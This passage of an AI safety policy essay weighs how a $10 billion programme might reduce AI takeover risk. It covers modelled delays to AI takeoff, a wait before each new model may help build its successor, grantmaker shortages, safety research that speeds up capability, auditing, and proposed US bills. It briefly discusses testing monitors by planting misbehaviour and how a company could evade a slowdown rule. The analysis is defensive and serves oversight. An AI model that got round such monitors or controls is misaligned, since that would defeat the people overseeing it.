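| Measure | Modelled delay | Later danger removed |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days | Under 1% |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | 10% |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | 30% |
| 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 | About a year | 64% |

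These four findings are linked through the AI Futures Project. Gould and Bostock use the project's takeoff model, Larsen and Dean published their proposal on its blog, and Gan's learning rate comes from its judgement about risk. If the group is wrong about how research speeds up, all the rows are wrong. Lifland's median estimate is that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months.

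However, judging Anthropic's delay by the 2 to 3 days alone undervalues it. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the benefit lasts for years. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it will. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered if Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved its computers to the next stage anyway. Another replied that, after such a public promise, an employee would probably expose a sham.

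A waiting period could matter most when other measures fail. If a company had to wait 60 days before using each new model to help build its successor, ten rounds of AI improving AI would take at least 20 months. Keeping this rule would prevent a takeoff within weeks if that takeoff depended on many such rounds. A single large discovery could still cause a fast takeoff, and a company could evade the rule by describing each improvement as too small to count.

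None of this would cost a government much. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. They think a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent a takeover, and they would use the year to arrange something more durable. The programme could pay for the auditors and for technology to monitor foreign companies with a small part of the $10 billion.

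| Use of the money | Main limit | Takeoff of weeks | Takeoff of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Too few experienced people | Only those already at work help | Helps |
| Computing power for safety | Lessons may not carry over to stronger models | Very little time to learn | Helps, most of all early on |
| Independent testing | Access and authority | Helps if inspectors are already inside | Helps |
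| Security | Time to install it | Helps if already in place | Helps |
| Defences outside AI companies | Many separate owners | Barriers help, recovery plans hardly | Helps |
| Time | Rivals who do not slow down | Strong if a rule already binds | Helps, but probably needs agreement with China |

### Too few people to spend it well

A field can receive money faster than it can use it. JulianHazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world decide on AI safety grants. A programme that spent $1 billion a year through them would give each another $17 million to $33 million to place every year, on top of a workload that is already growing quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to deploy. (80,000 Hours, a careers charity, gets most of its own funding from Coefficient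 Giving.)

Hurried donors tend to fund people they already know and projects that sound impressive. Some people in the field also accuse their peers of having made the danger worse, which suggests that a sudden $10 billion could do harm as well as good.

A reader replying to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* doubted that the shortage of grantmakers was so severe, and named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. That is a fair answer to a donor with $50 million, but $50 million is only half of 1% of the programme.

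The shortage of trained people affects some uses of the money more than others. Someone has to judge each of a thousand small research proposals, whereas a few officials could sign contracts for secure data centres or a large block of computing time. This favours spending the early money on equipment and security while the field trains more people.

### Safety research that makes AI stronger

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, showed how to train an AI system from people's judgements of its behaviour. They meant it as a step towards AI that does what people want. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race. Another discovery like that from the 10-billion-dollar programme could make the dangerous systems arrive sooner.

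People who defend such research answer that companies would soon have found the method anyway, because customers want models that follow instructions. They can add that a model nobody can steer is not obviously safer than one that people find useful. Both points are reasonable, but nobody can know how much sooner the method was found because of this research.

Gan tested this possibility by letting safety work speed up capability as well. The takeoff then ended sooner and customers lost less, so a regulator who had known in advance could have chosen more safety research. Not knowing raised the risk by up to 5.9 percentage points when customers gave up 11.5% of their services. That increase matters, but it is smaller than the 17 to 24 points by which the model's main plans lower the risk. Of the things the programme could buy, inspection and protecting model weights seem least likely to speed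 up capability.

### No agreed measure of progress

The effect of AI safety spending is harder to measure than that of a malaria charity, which can count nets and compare death rates. A safety laboratory can count its papers, but they may have no effect on whether a superintelligent system obeys anyone. Gan writes that testing the model would require knowing how quickly particular kinds of safety work reduce the assessed danger, which publication counts do not measure. Companies do not yet have even simpler figures. Anthropic's 6% relied on its best attempt to label a single week's work, and the company plans its computing power as one pool, without tracking each use separately.

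Without a way to measure results, a government could spend the entire $10 billion and not know whether it had achieved anything. This is the best reason to doubt premise 5, and spending more would not solve this problem.

Parts of the programme can be tested. A hired team can try to steal the weights of a test model. Testers can plant misbehaviour and measure how much of it a monitoring system catches, and operators can run a drill to time how long they need to shut down a data centre. Such tests cannot give the probability of a takeover, but they can show that a defence is useless before anyone relies on it. A cautious government could release the money in stages, with each stage depending on the test results.

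### Watchdogs with AI fortunes behind them

The money for checking AI companies increasingly comes from people who got rich from them. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI has come to depend on what those companies are worth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that two of the largest individual donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also have much of their wealth tied to AI. Chen asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent said Claude estimated 10% and that their own guess would be higher, if anything.

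A crash could leave evaluators without funds, but another of Chen's respondents suggested that money might matter much less then, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. This is a good answer to concerns about the size of the budget, since donors would have the most to give when AI was advancing fastest.

Spending more would not make inspectors more independent. They may hesitate to recommend a halt that would ruin their own funders. The Hugging Face investigation is some evidence against this concern, because its findings were unflattering to OpenAI. But it is only one report about one company, and nobody has yet had to recommend something that would cost donors most of their fortunes.

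Public money would remove that conflict but create another. Mills reports that President Trump has written, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" A government that thinks this way may not want its inspectors to find reasons for delay. Splitting the funding between Congress, donors with no AI shares and perhaps a levy on all developers would make it harder for any one funder to silence an inspector.

### What Congress might require

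In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and a power to control the pace of frontier AI development. Several members of Congress are working on similar ideas. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

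The proposals differ in how much they would require of companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

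Most of these measures would cost companies more than they would cost taxpayers. The government would mainly need skilled inspectors. A thousand inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $500 million a year, so the $10 billion programme could pay them for twenty years.

The difficulty is timing, because most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passing. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, it would not fully apply until the middle of 2028, and Lifland and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before then. A programme that began immediately could recruit and train the inspectors during those 18 months, and place them in any company that agreed to let them in.
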